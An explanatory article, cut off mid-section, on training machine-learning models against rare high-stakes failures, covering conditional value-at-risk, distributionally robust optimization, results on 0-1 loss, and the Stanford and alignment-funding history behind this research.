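# From tail-risk objectives to high-stakes reliability: training machine-learning systems against rare failures

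## Average performance and rare failures

Training against rare failures is a branch of machine learning that deals with mistakes a system seldom makes but that have serious consequences. Standard training methods improve a system's average performance, and an error that occurs once in a hundred thousand uses barely changes the average error rate, whether the error is a wrong caption or a car hitting a pedestrian.

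Two groups of researchers took up the problem. Statisticians and computer scientists at Stanford University and elsewhere, working mostly around 2017, changed the quantity that training minimizes so that a model's worst cases count more. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, Paul Christiano asked for something stricter in *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016): a system that never makes certain errors, even in new situations. Both groups start from the vocabulary of ordinary statistical learning.

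### Learning from an average

A model is a function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label or an email into a probability that it is spam. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, written θ. An example, written z, is an input together with its correct answer. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on that example. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

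The engineer wants a small expected loss, which is the mean loss over the inputs the model will meet, each counted in proportion to how often it comes up:

R(θ) = E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)]

Here P is the distribution of the data, the rule that gives every possible example its probability, and Z is an example drawn from it. Nobody knows P. What the engineer has is a sample of n examples, so training minimizes the average loss on those instead:

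(1/n) × [ℓ(θ; z₁) + ℓ(θ; z₂) + … + ℓ(θ; zₙ)]

Empirical risk minimization trains a model to minimize its average loss on the training examples ("risk" is the statistical term for expected loss). A neural network with at least as many parameters as training examples can make this average small by memorizing the examples, as *mixup* (2017) points out. Engineers therefore hold back some data as a test set and measure the average loss on it.

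Using a model's performance on a training sample to predict its performance on later inputs requires assuming that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution P that will produce those inputs. If that holds, a large sample resembles P closely enough that a model with a low average loss on the sample will probably have a low average loss on later inputs. Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, state the usual guarantee. For small δ and ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's expected loss lies within ε of the best that any model under consideration could reach. The δ allows for the chance of an unlucky sample. Because the guarantee concerns only the mean loss, a model can satisfy it with a tiny ε and still do terribly on a particular input if that input is rare enough.

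### When the inputs change

The assumption often fails because of distribution shift, which is any difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that learns its habits in an office and then works on a factory floor, where some of those habits are dangerous. They worry most about bad decisions made without any signal that the robot is in a situation it can't handle.

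A shift can be just a change in the proportions of groups already in the data. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) gives speech recognition as an example of a system that does worse on groups its data set underrepresents, in this case speakers with minority accents. If a company moves its product to a region where such an accent is common, the average error rises even though the product works as well as before for each speaker. The paper also cites work in which models did worse on new test data that researchers had collected by the same procedure as the old.

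A failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the system, as a recent experiment on school arithmetic shows. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in each of nine word problems to make roughly 100,000 versions, and looked at where small language models went wrong. One of the models was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model run at its low reasoning setting. About 82% of its failures on a problem about a juggler, some of whose golf balls are blue, came on versions where the blue fraction was 2/7. The model would therefore make far more errors on a worksheet about sevenths than its average over all versions suggests.

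Despite this, empirical risk minimization is still the most common approach, according to *Mixup Regularization* (2025), which also notes that in practice data are finite and later inputs may not match those already collected.

### Quantiles and tails

The mean is one of many ways to summarize a model's losses. Suppose a model is run on 1,000 test inputs and the losses are sorted from smallest to largest. The 0.95 quantile is the 950th loss, the smallest value that at least 95% of the losses do not exceed. In general, the β quantile is the smallest number u for which the probability of a loss of u or less is at least β. The cases beyond this quantile form the upper tail, and the tail fraction α is their share of the total. For β = 0.95, α is 5%, or 50 of the 1,000 inputs.

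A quantile marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. Two models can have the same 0.95 quantile even if one has losses ten times larger beyond it. Researchers who care about bad cases therefore tend to use the average loss inside the tail, known as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), or a related method called distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Holland and Tanabe describe a simple version for a finite sample, which averages only the k largest losses. When k equals the sample size, this is the ordinary mean, and when k = 1, it is the largest observed loss.

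### Classifiers and their two kinds of error

Much of the work on rare failures concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. One example is a filter that blocks harmful messages. It gives each message a score between 0 and 1, roughly an estimate of how likely the message is to be harmful, and blocks every message that scores above a decision threshold set by its operators. Its errors are either false negatives, which are harmful messages it lets through, or false positives, which are harmless messages it blocks.

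Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives. At the extreme, the filter lets no harmful messages through because it blocks everything, which makes it useless. A demand for zero false negatives therefore means little unless the filter must also let ordinary messages pass. False positives can be a serious problem even well short of that extreme. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a million messages contain about 100 harmful ones, and a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless messages will stop nearly 10,000 of them.

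Overall accuracy is a poor guide to rare failures. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that never blocks anything is right 99.99% of the time but misses every harmful message. Holland and Tanabe list this among the known defects of optimizing the average, noting that a model with the lowest possible overall error rate can still perform very poorly on a very rare category.

The meaning of a quoted failure rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose the filter has a false negative rate of 10%, meaning it misses one harmful message in ten. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the filter's failure rate p, the probability that one use of the system produces the failure, is 10% of one in 10,000, or one in 100,000. On a forum where one message in 100 is harmful, the same filter with the same false negative rate would have a failure rate of one in 1,000.

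### Small rates, many uses

A failure rate of one in 100,000 sounds safe. Whether it is safe depends on the number of uses. If a system fails with probability p each time, the expected number of failures in n uses is n × p, and if the uses are independent the chance of no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

For p = 1/100,000, the filter is expected to fail np = 10 times in a million uses, and the chance of no failures is e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. For a 99% chance of no failures, p would have to fall to about one in 100 million, a thousand times lower. These probabilities rest on the idealization that failures are independent. Real failures may cluster, for example when many users send the same troublesome input on the same day. Clustering makes a run with no failures more likely than the formula gives, but it doesn't change the expected number of failures.

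Engineers often count such rates in nines. The usage is familiar from data centers, where two nines means that a service is available 99% of the time and three nines means 99.9%, as Microsoft's *Reliability metrics* explains. For single uses of a model, a failure rate of p corresponds to −log₁₀(p) nines, so a model that fails once in 10,000 uses has four nines, or 99.99% success. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. In a million queries, a system with three nines fails about 1,000 times and a system with five nines about 10 times, as Kim and colleagues note.

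Those two systems would probably score about the same on an ordinary test of a few hundred questions. Smaller gaps are even harder to notice. Kim and colleagues estimated how often two small models fail on one of their arithmetic problems when the answer is decided by majority vote over 16 attempts. The estimated failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both models are more than 99.9% accurate on that problem, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails 2.4 times as often.

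*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares current practice in AI with the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. People who evaluate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, still mostly report the share of tasks completed. That figure counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file as one failure each. Nines have the same limitation because they measure how often a system fails, not how much damage each failure does.

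### Three different goals

People use "reliable" to mean at least three things: a low average loss, a low loss on the worst few percent of cases, and no catastrophe on any input. The best model can depend on which meaning is used. Suppose a loss of 100 is a catastrophe and a loss of 10 or less is only a nuisance. Model A has a loss of 0 on 95% of inputs, 100 on one input in 100,000, and 10 on the rest. Model B has a loss of 100 on one input in 100,000 and 1 on the rest. Model C has a loss of 2 on every input.

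| Model | Average loss | Average loss on the worst 5% | Expected catastrophes in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10.02 | 10 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.02 | 10 |
| C | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

A has the best average and B has the best tail, but B fails catastrophically as often as A does, and only C avoids catastrophe. A catastrophe on one input in 100,000 is such a small part of the worst 5% that it adds only about 0.02 to the tail average. The ranking depends on the numbers. If a catastrophe counted as 10,000 instead of 100, B's tail average would rise to about 3 and C would have the best tail, while A would still have the best mean.

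Around 2017, the standard goal was a low average loss. In the lecture slides *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Namkoong (2018) remarked that optimizing average-case performance was "still common" in statistics and machine learning, whereas operations research, economics and finance routinely allowed for risk aversion. Tail-risk objectives such as CVaR and DRO aimed for a low loss on the worst cases, and Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that this approach gives up some average performance for lower losses on hard inputs. One strand of alignment research came to aim at avoiding catastrophe on every input.

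Average performance is the right goal for many purposes. In a later essay, *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over a long period counts. Distribution shift is then a temporary problem. The system does badly on the new inputs until its developers retrain it on them, and the total harm in the meantime is small. Christiano argues that over T decisions, the system should fall short of an ideal one by at most an amount on the order of ρ × k × √T, where ρ is the most harm a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on the shortfall per decision shrinks toward zero as T grows. But if the system can do most of the possible damage within k decisions, the bound offers no useful guarantee, because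 that damage may happen before the developers retrain.

Christiano's catastrophe goal is for failures that must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. He scores a learning system separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and on the reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs, so that good ordinary performance cannot offset a catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score for AI agents and treat them as hard constraints, because an agent can behave safely 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

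Daniel Ziegler worked on this problem at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, where it was called high-stakes reliability. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), he said that a sufficiently intelligent system with any influence over the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions, so its developers would need it to get things right every time, "or very close to every time".

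## How conditional value-at-risk and distributionally robust optimization work

Conditional value-at-risk comes from finance, where a bank wants a single number for how much a portfolio could lose. Engineers and planners need a similar number when they design for storms or uncertain demand. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, considers the obvious candidates. The expected loss suits decisions whose gains and losses average out over a long run, but being safe on average is not enough for a building. The largest possible loss is too cautious a measure, because there may be no design that can withstand every conceivable flood and earthquake.

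Value-at-risk (VaR) at the 95% level is the 0.95 quantile of the loss. International banking regulations use it. VaR ignores how large losses get beyond the quantile, and it can make diversification look like an increase in risk. Suppose a bank makes two loans that fail independently, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. Each loan alone has a VaR of 0, because its chance of any loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100.

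Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Stated for losses, they are roughly these:

- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- A portfolio that never loses more than another is no riskier than it.
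- Two portfolios together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR lacks the last of these properties. CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, has all four. At α = 5%, each loan has a CVaR of 80, and the pair has a CVaR of about 103, well below the sum of their separate CVaRs, 160. Rockafellar recalls that before CVaR, researchers had found essentially no coherent measure of much practical use.

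### A formula that finds the tail by itself

Following the definition directly takes two steps, finding the quantile and then averaging the losses beyond it. This is awkward in training, because every change to the model moves the quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, which the *Journal of Risk* published in 2000, found a formula that does both at once. In the notation of tail fractions, where their 95% level is α = 5%, it reads

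CVaR_α(L) = min over η of { η + E[(L − η)₊] / α }

Here L is the loss, and (L − η)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't.

η is a trial value for where the tail begins. Raising it by a small amount d increases the first term by d and reduces the second by d × P(L > η)/α, because every loss above η now exceeds it by d less. So raising η lowers the total while more than a fraction α of the losses lie above it, and raises the total once fewer do. The total is smallest when that fraction is exactly α, which makes η the VaR. At that point, E[(L − η)₊]/α is the average amount by which the tail losses exceed η, and adding η gives the average tail loss.

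Suppose model A has a loss of 1 on each of 100 equally likely cases, while model B has a loss of 0 on 99 of them and 60 on the other. B has the lower average loss, 0.6 against 1. At α = 5%, CVaR is the average loss over the five worst cases, which is 1 for A and (60 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 12 for B.

The formula agrees. For any η between 0 and 60, only one of B's losses exceeds η, and the expression in braces is

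η + 0.01 × (60 − η)/0.05 = 12 + 0.8η

which is smallest at η = 0. Below zero all 100 losses exceed η and the expression becomes 12 − 19η, which grows as η falls. The minimum is therefore 12, at η = 0, which is also B's 95th-smallest loss.

When several losses tie at the VaR, CVaR counts only as many of them as it needs to fill the worst 5%. For B, it averages the one bad case with just enough of the zeros to make up that 5%. The result differs from both the average of the losses strictly above the VaR, which is 60, and the average of those at or above it, which is 0.6. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper avoided this problem by assuming that the loss distribution has no jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers distributions with jumps, which include the losses on any finite data set.

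Whether A or B is better depends on α. B's CVaR is 0.6/α for any α of 1% or more, so B beats A only when the average covers more than the worst 60% of cases.

The main advantage for training is that η can be treated as another model parameter. Minimizing over θ and η together produces the model with the lowest CVaR, and usually its VaR as well. If the loss is a convex function of θ (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one), the joint problem is convex too. Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on a portfolio of large-company shares, small-company shares and US government bonds. They assumed normally distributed returns, for which the portfolio with the lowest variance at the required average return also had the lowest CVaR, so they knew the right answer in advance.

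### The same objective as a game

Distributionally robust optimization starts from a different problem, distribution shift, and treats training as a game. The engineer picks the parameters θ. An opponent then looks at θ and picks a distribution Q, from an agreed uncertainty set U, that makes the expected loss as large as possible. The engineer wants the θ for which this worst case is least bad:

minimize over θ: max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)]

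The interesting choices of U lie between two extremes. If U contains only P, the distribution behind the training data, the result is ordinary training. If U contains every distribution, the opponent puts all the probability on the worst input, so the engineer minimizes the largest loss.

In many versions, the opponent can only reweight examples, multiplying the probability of each example z by a factor r(z). The factors cannot be negative and must average 1 under P so that the new probabilities sum to 1. The expected loss under Q is then E_P[r(Z) × ℓ(θ; Z)].

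Suppose that no factor may exceed 1/α. The opponent's best plan is to start with the worst cases and raise each one to the cap. The worst fraction α of cases then holds all the probability, so the expected loss is the average over that fraction, which is CVaR. In the example the cap is 20, so the probability of model B's bad case can rise from 1% to 20%, which again gives 0.2 × 60 = 12.

Duchi and Namkoong describe CVaR at level α as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. If a model's CVaR at 5% is 12, its average loss is at most 12 on every group that makes up at least 5% of the data, such as speakers of one dialect or photographs taken at dusk. Computing this bound does not require group labels. However, the worst 5% will usually be a mixture of unrelated hard cases, and its average loss may be far above that of any real group.

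By a theorem in Rockafellar's tutorial, every coherent measure of risk, including CVaR, corresponds to exactly one closed, convex set of reweightings, and the measure equals the worst expected loss over that set. Choosing a coherent risk measure is therefore the same as choosing an uncertainty set of this kind. VaR has no such set because it isn't coherent.

### The chi-squared ball

A cap limits each weight separately. The alternative is to limit how far the weights stray from 1 overall. In Duchi and Namkoong's notation the chi-squared divergence of Q from P is

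D(Q‖P) = ½ × E_P[(r(Z) − 1)²]

and the chi-squared ball of radius ρ is the set of all Q with a divergence of at most ρ. Inside the ball, the opponent may multiply the probability of a rare input by a very large factor, provided that most other weights stay close to 1.

Searching over all these distributions looks hard, but the search has a dual form, an equivalent problem with only one unknown number:

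worst expected loss = min over η of { η + √(1 + 2ρ) × √(E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]) }

A short argument explains both this bound and the one for CVaR. Because the weights average 1, E_P[rℓ] equals η + E_P[r(ℓ − η)] for any η. Replacing ℓ − η by (ℓ − η)₊ cannot make this smaller. If no weight exceeds 1/α, the result is at most η + E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/α, which is the expression in the CVaR formula. In the chi-squared ball, the mean of r² is at most 1 + 2ρ, and the dual form above follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Each η therefore gives an upper bound on the expected loss the opponent can achieve. The opponent can attain the smallest of these bounds, though proving that takes more work.

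CVaR counts each excess over η in proportion to its size, while the chi-squared objective squares it, so the largest losses count for more. If the ball is small enough that no weight has to fall to zero, the chi-squared objective equals the mean loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation. Model B's losses have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 5.97, so with ρ = 1 its worst expected loss is 0.6 + 1.41 × 5.97, or about 9.0.

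The radius is harder to choose than α. Duchi and Namkoong leave open how best to choose the divergence and radius, but they offer rules of thumb. One is to sort the training examples into five groups by the value the model has to predict, hold out a fifth of each group, and keep the setting whose worst result across the five held-out sets is best.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, base the radius on the smallest group the engineer wants to protect. They leave out the factor ½ and use a radius of (1/α − 1)² for a group with share α, which is 361 for a group of 5%. This radius is larger than necessary for any group smaller than half the population. The weights that turn the whole population into the group never exceed 1/α, so their mean square is at most 1/α and the divergence is at most 1/α − 1, which is 19 for the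 5% group. Even a ball of radius 19 is more pessimistic than CVaR at 5%, because it also contains distributions that put far more probability on a few cases. The table compares what the opponent can do to model B under each rule. Model A scores 1 in every row.

| Limit on the opponent | Probability placed on B's bad case | B's worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No change allowed (ordinary mean) | 1% | 0.6 |
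| Chi-squared ball, ρ = 1 | 15% | 9.0 |
| No weight above 20 (CVaR at 5%) | 20% | 12 |
| Chi-squared ball, ρ = 9.5 (radius 19 without the ½) | 44% | 26.6 |
| No limit | 100% | 60 |

Protection against larger shifts can also require more data. Duchi and Namkoong study a family of divergences that grow like the k-th power of the weights, with chi-squared at k = 2. Smaller values of k penalize large weights less, so the opponent can use larger ones. At k = 2, leaving aside logarithmic factors, the gap between the trained model's worst-case loss and the best achievable one shrinks like 1/√n for n training examples, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times the data. At k = 1.5, the gap shrinks like 1/∛n, and the same improvement takes 1,000 times the data. They also prove that no other method can achieve essentially better rates in the worst case.

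### Moving inputs instead of reweighting them

Reweighting cannot give any probability to an input that has zero probability under P, and in practice P is the training sample. For example, reweighting a driving data set that contains no snow cannot add snowy conditions to it.

A Wasserstein ball lets the opponent change the inputs themselves. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, begin with a cost c(z, z₀) for moving an example from z₀ to z, typically the squared distance between them. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of rearranging one into the other. The ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within distance ρ of P, so the opponent can move all the inputs slightly or a few of them a long way. If the engineer sets the cost of changing a label to infinity, the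 opponent can alter a photograph but not its correct answer.

This problem has a dual form as well:

worst expected loss = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ_γ(θ; Z)] }

where φ_γ(θ; z₀) = max over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ × c(z, z₀) }

For each example, the opponent chooses the replacement z that most increases the loss after subtracting a penalty for the move, and γ scales that penalty. Suppose the loss rises by 3 for every unit that an input moves to the right, the penalty is γ times the squared distance, and the mean squared distance can be at most ρ = 0.04. The opponent then moves each input to the right by 3/(2γ). The limit is reached exactly when γ = 7.5, at which every input moves by 0.2 and the mean loss rises by 0.6.

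For networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose output has a sharp corner, Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst replacement is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They avoid this by requiring a loss that changes smoothly with the input and by fixing a large penalty γ for moving the data instead of the ball's radius ρ. When the penalty is large enough, the search for the worst replacement has a single peak, and a few steps of gradient ascent get close to it. But a large penalty corresponds to a small ball, so they promise only "small to moderate" robustness.

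### Training with stochastic gradient descent

Engineers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. At each step they draw a small random batch of examples, compute the gradient of its average loss (the direction of change in θ that raises the loss fastest), and move θ slightly the opposite way. Each of these robust objectives needs a modified step.

The simplest way to minimize CVaR is to update η along with θ. Examples in the batch with a loss below η contribute nothing to the update to θ, and those above it contribute their usual gradient multiplied by 1/α. The threshold η moves up if more than a fraction α of the batch lies above it and down if less does. With α = 5% and a batch of 100, only about five examples contribute to each update to θ, so the updates are noisier than in ordinary training and most of the computation goes into identifying which examples to ignore.

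Another method computes the losses, explicitly finds the opponent's best weights for them, and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, treating the weights as fixed. Duchi and Namkoong did this for chi-squared and related balls on data sets of up to roughly 100,000 examples, using the whole data set at each step and a fast search for the weights.

Doing the same on small batches takes less computation but introduces a bias. Suppose model B's losses arrive as independent draws in batches of 20. At α = 5%, the tail of a batch is its single largest loss. The bad case turns up in only 18% of batches, so the average batch CVaR is about 10.9, below the true value of 12. With batches of 100 it is about 11.99. On average, the error is always downward, because a small batch tends to miss the rare cases that make up the tail. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020)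 proves that, for convex losses, suitable algorithms can still solve both the CVaR and the chi-squared problem with a number of gradient evaluations that depends on neither the size of the training set nor the number of parameters. Neural networks generally don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover them, though it can still serve as a guide.

The Wasserstein version changes the training examples rather than their weights. Sinha and colleagues' algorithm draws an example and uses gradient ascent on its input to increase the loss minus a penalty for moving it. The algorithm then updates θ as usual on the altered example. This is a form of adversarial training, which searches for inputs that a model handles badly and trains the model on them. Their implementation took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

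### Failures that are yes or no

Everything so far has depended on some losses being larger than others. A catastrophe in Christiano's sense either happens or doesn't, so the natural loss is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the mean loss is the failure rate p. The worst fraction α of cases then contains nothing but failures if p is at least α. Otherwise it contains all the failures, padded out with successes. Hence

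CVaR_α = min(1, p/α)

When the failure rate p is below α, CVaR equals p/α. At α = 5%, a system that fails once in 100,000 uses has a CVaR of 0.0002, and halving that requires halving p. CVaR therefore ranks any two such systems exactly as the average does. Lowering α to concentrate on the failures doesn't help. Once α reaches p, CVaR is 1 for that system and for every system that fails more often, so the objective no longer distinguishes between them.

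Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this holds well beyond CVaR. Their theorem covers 0-1 loss when an opponent can reweight examples freely within a ball set by an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes chi-squared. A classifier whose worst-case error rate is below 1 has a lower worst-case error rate than another classifier exactly when its ordinary error rate is lower. If a classifier's worst-case error rate is 1, every classifier with an equal or higher ordinary error rate also has a worst-case error rate of 1. The same holds for error rates measured on a finite sample.

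With only two possible losses, the opponent can raise the expected loss only by shifting probability from right answers to wrong ones, and how much it can shift depends only on the failure rate p. In the chi-squared ball with ρ = 1, a failure rate of one in 100,000 becomes a worst-case rate of about 0.45%, but a system with a lower p still has a lower worst-case rate than one with a higher p.

Engineers don't train directly on the 0-or-1 loss because it is flat almost everywhere and so has no useful gradient. They use a smooth stand-in such as the logistic loss, which grows as the classifier becomes more confidently wrong. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems about these stand-ins. The first assumes that the engineer knows the true distribution and can choose any classifier. For a large class of common stand-ins and a differentiable f, the robust objective then has a solution that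 makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate. The second applies to real models with a single numerical output, including neural networks, trained on finite data. Any point where robust training settles is also a point where ordinary training could settle with a steeper loss, one that reacts more strongly to large errors.

This last result rules out less than the paper's title suggests. A steeper loss can lead a limited model to a different classifier, which might happen to be better on some shifted distribution, but the theorem removes the reason to expect that improvement. Hu and colleagues' experiments support this. They trained linear classifiers on eight standard data sets, and unstructured DRO had a higher average test error than ordinary training on all eight, though the difference was only 0.1 percentage points on one. They suspect that unstructured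 DRO was too sensitive to outliers.

The theorem does not apply to graded losses, as models A and B show: B has the lower average loss but the higher CVaR. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about regression, where a model predicts a quantity and the engineer cares about the size of its errors in use as well as in training. In that setting, a steeper loss may make the model more robust, although outliers remain a danger. Developers can sometimes grade a yes-or-no failure too, for example by scoring how close a car came to a pedestrian instead of only whether it hit one. How much this helps depends on whether near misses and collisions have the same causes.

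The theorem doesn't cover a Wasserstein ball either, because its opponent moves inputs. Two classifiers with the same failure rate can differ in how close ordinary inputs lie to inputs they misclassify, and the opponent can increase the loss more when that distance is short. Training against this opponent protects only against changes within its budget, so it may still miss failures on inputs unlike anything in the data.

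Hu and colleagues' remedy is to give the opponent less freedom. The engineer divides the data into groups, and the opponent may change how common each group is but not the relative weights of the examples within it. Suppose 90% of a filter's messages are in English and 10% in Welsh. Filter F is wrong on 1% of the English messages and 11% of the Welsh ones, or 2% overall. Filter G is wrong on 2.5% of both. An opponent who can reweight individual messages does less damage to F than to G, because F makes fewer errors overall. An opponent who can change only the mix of languages cannot raise G's error rate. If the radius is 0.5 (in the version without the ½), that opponent can raise the share of Welsh to about 31%, which makes G the better filter because F's error rate rises to 4.1%.

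Experiments with this structured version matched the theory. On a letter-recognition data set, the worst-case error rate under changes in the class proportions fell from 36.6% with ordinary training to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. But the engineer has to supply the groups. If the dangerous messages are oddly phrased ones scattered across both languages, an opponent who can only change the proportion of Welsh cannot single them out.

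## Worst-case objectives in Stanford's reliability research, 2015 to 2020

Much of the early machine-learning work on these objectives took place at Stanford, and funders who were worried about the risks of advanced AI paid for part of it. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, announced plans to divide about $7 million among 37 research teams. The money came from Elon Musk and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

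One grant, of $255,160, went to Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) includes the text of his proposal. Liang objected that existing methods prepare a model for a single set of test conditions, so a self-driving car could do well in most weather but arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster. He planned to use minimax optimization to train models that would suit any target distribution within a "safe" family. DRO uses the same minimax approach, with the safe family as the uncertainty set. He also wanted systems to detect, while running, that their assumptions had failed and switch to a reasonable fallback.

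In a later interview on the same page, Liang said that average accuracy, the usual measure of success, "is not a good interface for AI safety", and asked what anyone should do with a system that is 80% reliable. He wanted systems that answer "I don't know" when they lack a reliable answer, which is better than a dangerous guess when a user asks how many painkillers to take.

Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017), in the workshop slides *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, give a further reason to distrust the average. If a model errs on 1% of inputs, an agent searching for the action with the highest predicted value, or an adversary searching for the lowest, may end up in exactly that 1%. One of their alternatives is selective prediction, in which the model must either answer correctly or reply "don't know". Their method assumes that some mapping from questions to answers within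 the model family makes no errors. If all the mappings that fit the training data agree on a new question, their answer must be right, because the error-free mapping is among them. Checking every mapping is slow, so the method picks two at random and answers only when they agree. They tried it on questions about US geography, with 800 for training and 280 for testing. The guarantee covers each answer separately, but it fails if no mapping in the family is free of errors.

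### Workshops and a larger grant

Jacob Steinhardt, also at Stanford, organized two workshops in 2016 with Liang and others, both called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. The first was in New York in June. In *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) invited papers for it on very novel inputs and on situations where failure has serious consequences. Two of his fellow organizers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Kumar reports that one topic of discussion was how to train systems with risk-sensitive objectives. The second workshop was in Barcelona in December. CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk, co-sponsored it and counted 29 papers. In his call for papers, Steinhardt thanks Open Philanthropy for its support.

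Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes the New York workshop as good for the field and discloses that Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about proposals that are nominally about AI safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway, though it did not name any projects.

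In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students, after a planning grant of $25,000 in March. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) lists four topics from which Liang would choose:

- robustness against adversarial attacks
- verification that machine-learning systems correctly implement their design
- models that know what they don't know
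- supervision in natural language

DRO is not on the list, though two of the DRO papers below acknowledge an Open Philanthropy award. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches were most promising, and attributed this to differing intuitions. It chose to leave his agenda open and discuss the disagreements over time. Liang had already persuaded its program officer, Daniel Dewey, that one line of research Dewey had doubted was likely to be useful.

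Good Ventures' *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records a further $1.5 million over three years for research that Liang led. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 for Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr's work on machine-learning security at Stanford. One stated reason was that such work "probes worst-case performance of learned models".

These records show who paid and what they hoped for, but they don't show that alignment researchers shaped the mathematics, most of which came from finance and operations research. The clearest documented contact between the two groups is the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Steinhardt and Christiano wrote with Dario Amodei and three others.

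### Risk-sensitive criteria in *Concrete Problems*

Amodei and colleagues discuss these objectives for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some may be disastrous. Engineers can hard-code protection against a few known dangers, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Hard-coding is unlikely to work for an agent that runs a power grid, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

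One alternative is to stop optimizing expected total reward. Amodei and colleagues mention three replacements from earlier research: optimizing worst-case performance, keeping the probability of very bad performance small, and penalizing the variance of performance. Only the second directly limits how often disasters happen, and a variance penalty also counts unusually good results against the agent. In 2016 nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks, but Amodei and colleagues thought some of them should work there in principle.

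"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls for systems that often do well under distribution shift and can detect when they are doing badly. A standard remedy for distribution shift is to reweight the training examples so that they resemble the new inputs. This requires knowing what the new inputs look like, and it assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, which engineers cannot test without labels for the new inputs. If the training inputs and new inputs differ greatly, a few examples get enormous weights and the resulting estimate becomes useless. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does not require knowing the new distribution, but it prepares the system for many distributions that may never occur.

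### Groups that shrink when a model serves them badly

With funding from Open Philanthropy, Hashimoto and colleagues applied distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to a model that its developers keep retraining on data from its users. A small group of users contributes little to the average loss, so ordinary training tends to leave it with higher losses. Some of the group then stop using the product, so the next training set contains fewer of them, and the retrained model performs even worse for those who remain.

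In their model of this loop, λ_k is the expected number of users in group k, R_k is the group's average loss, ν(R_k) is the fraction of its members who stay, and b_k is the number who join in each round:

next λ_k = λ_k × ν(R_k) + b_k

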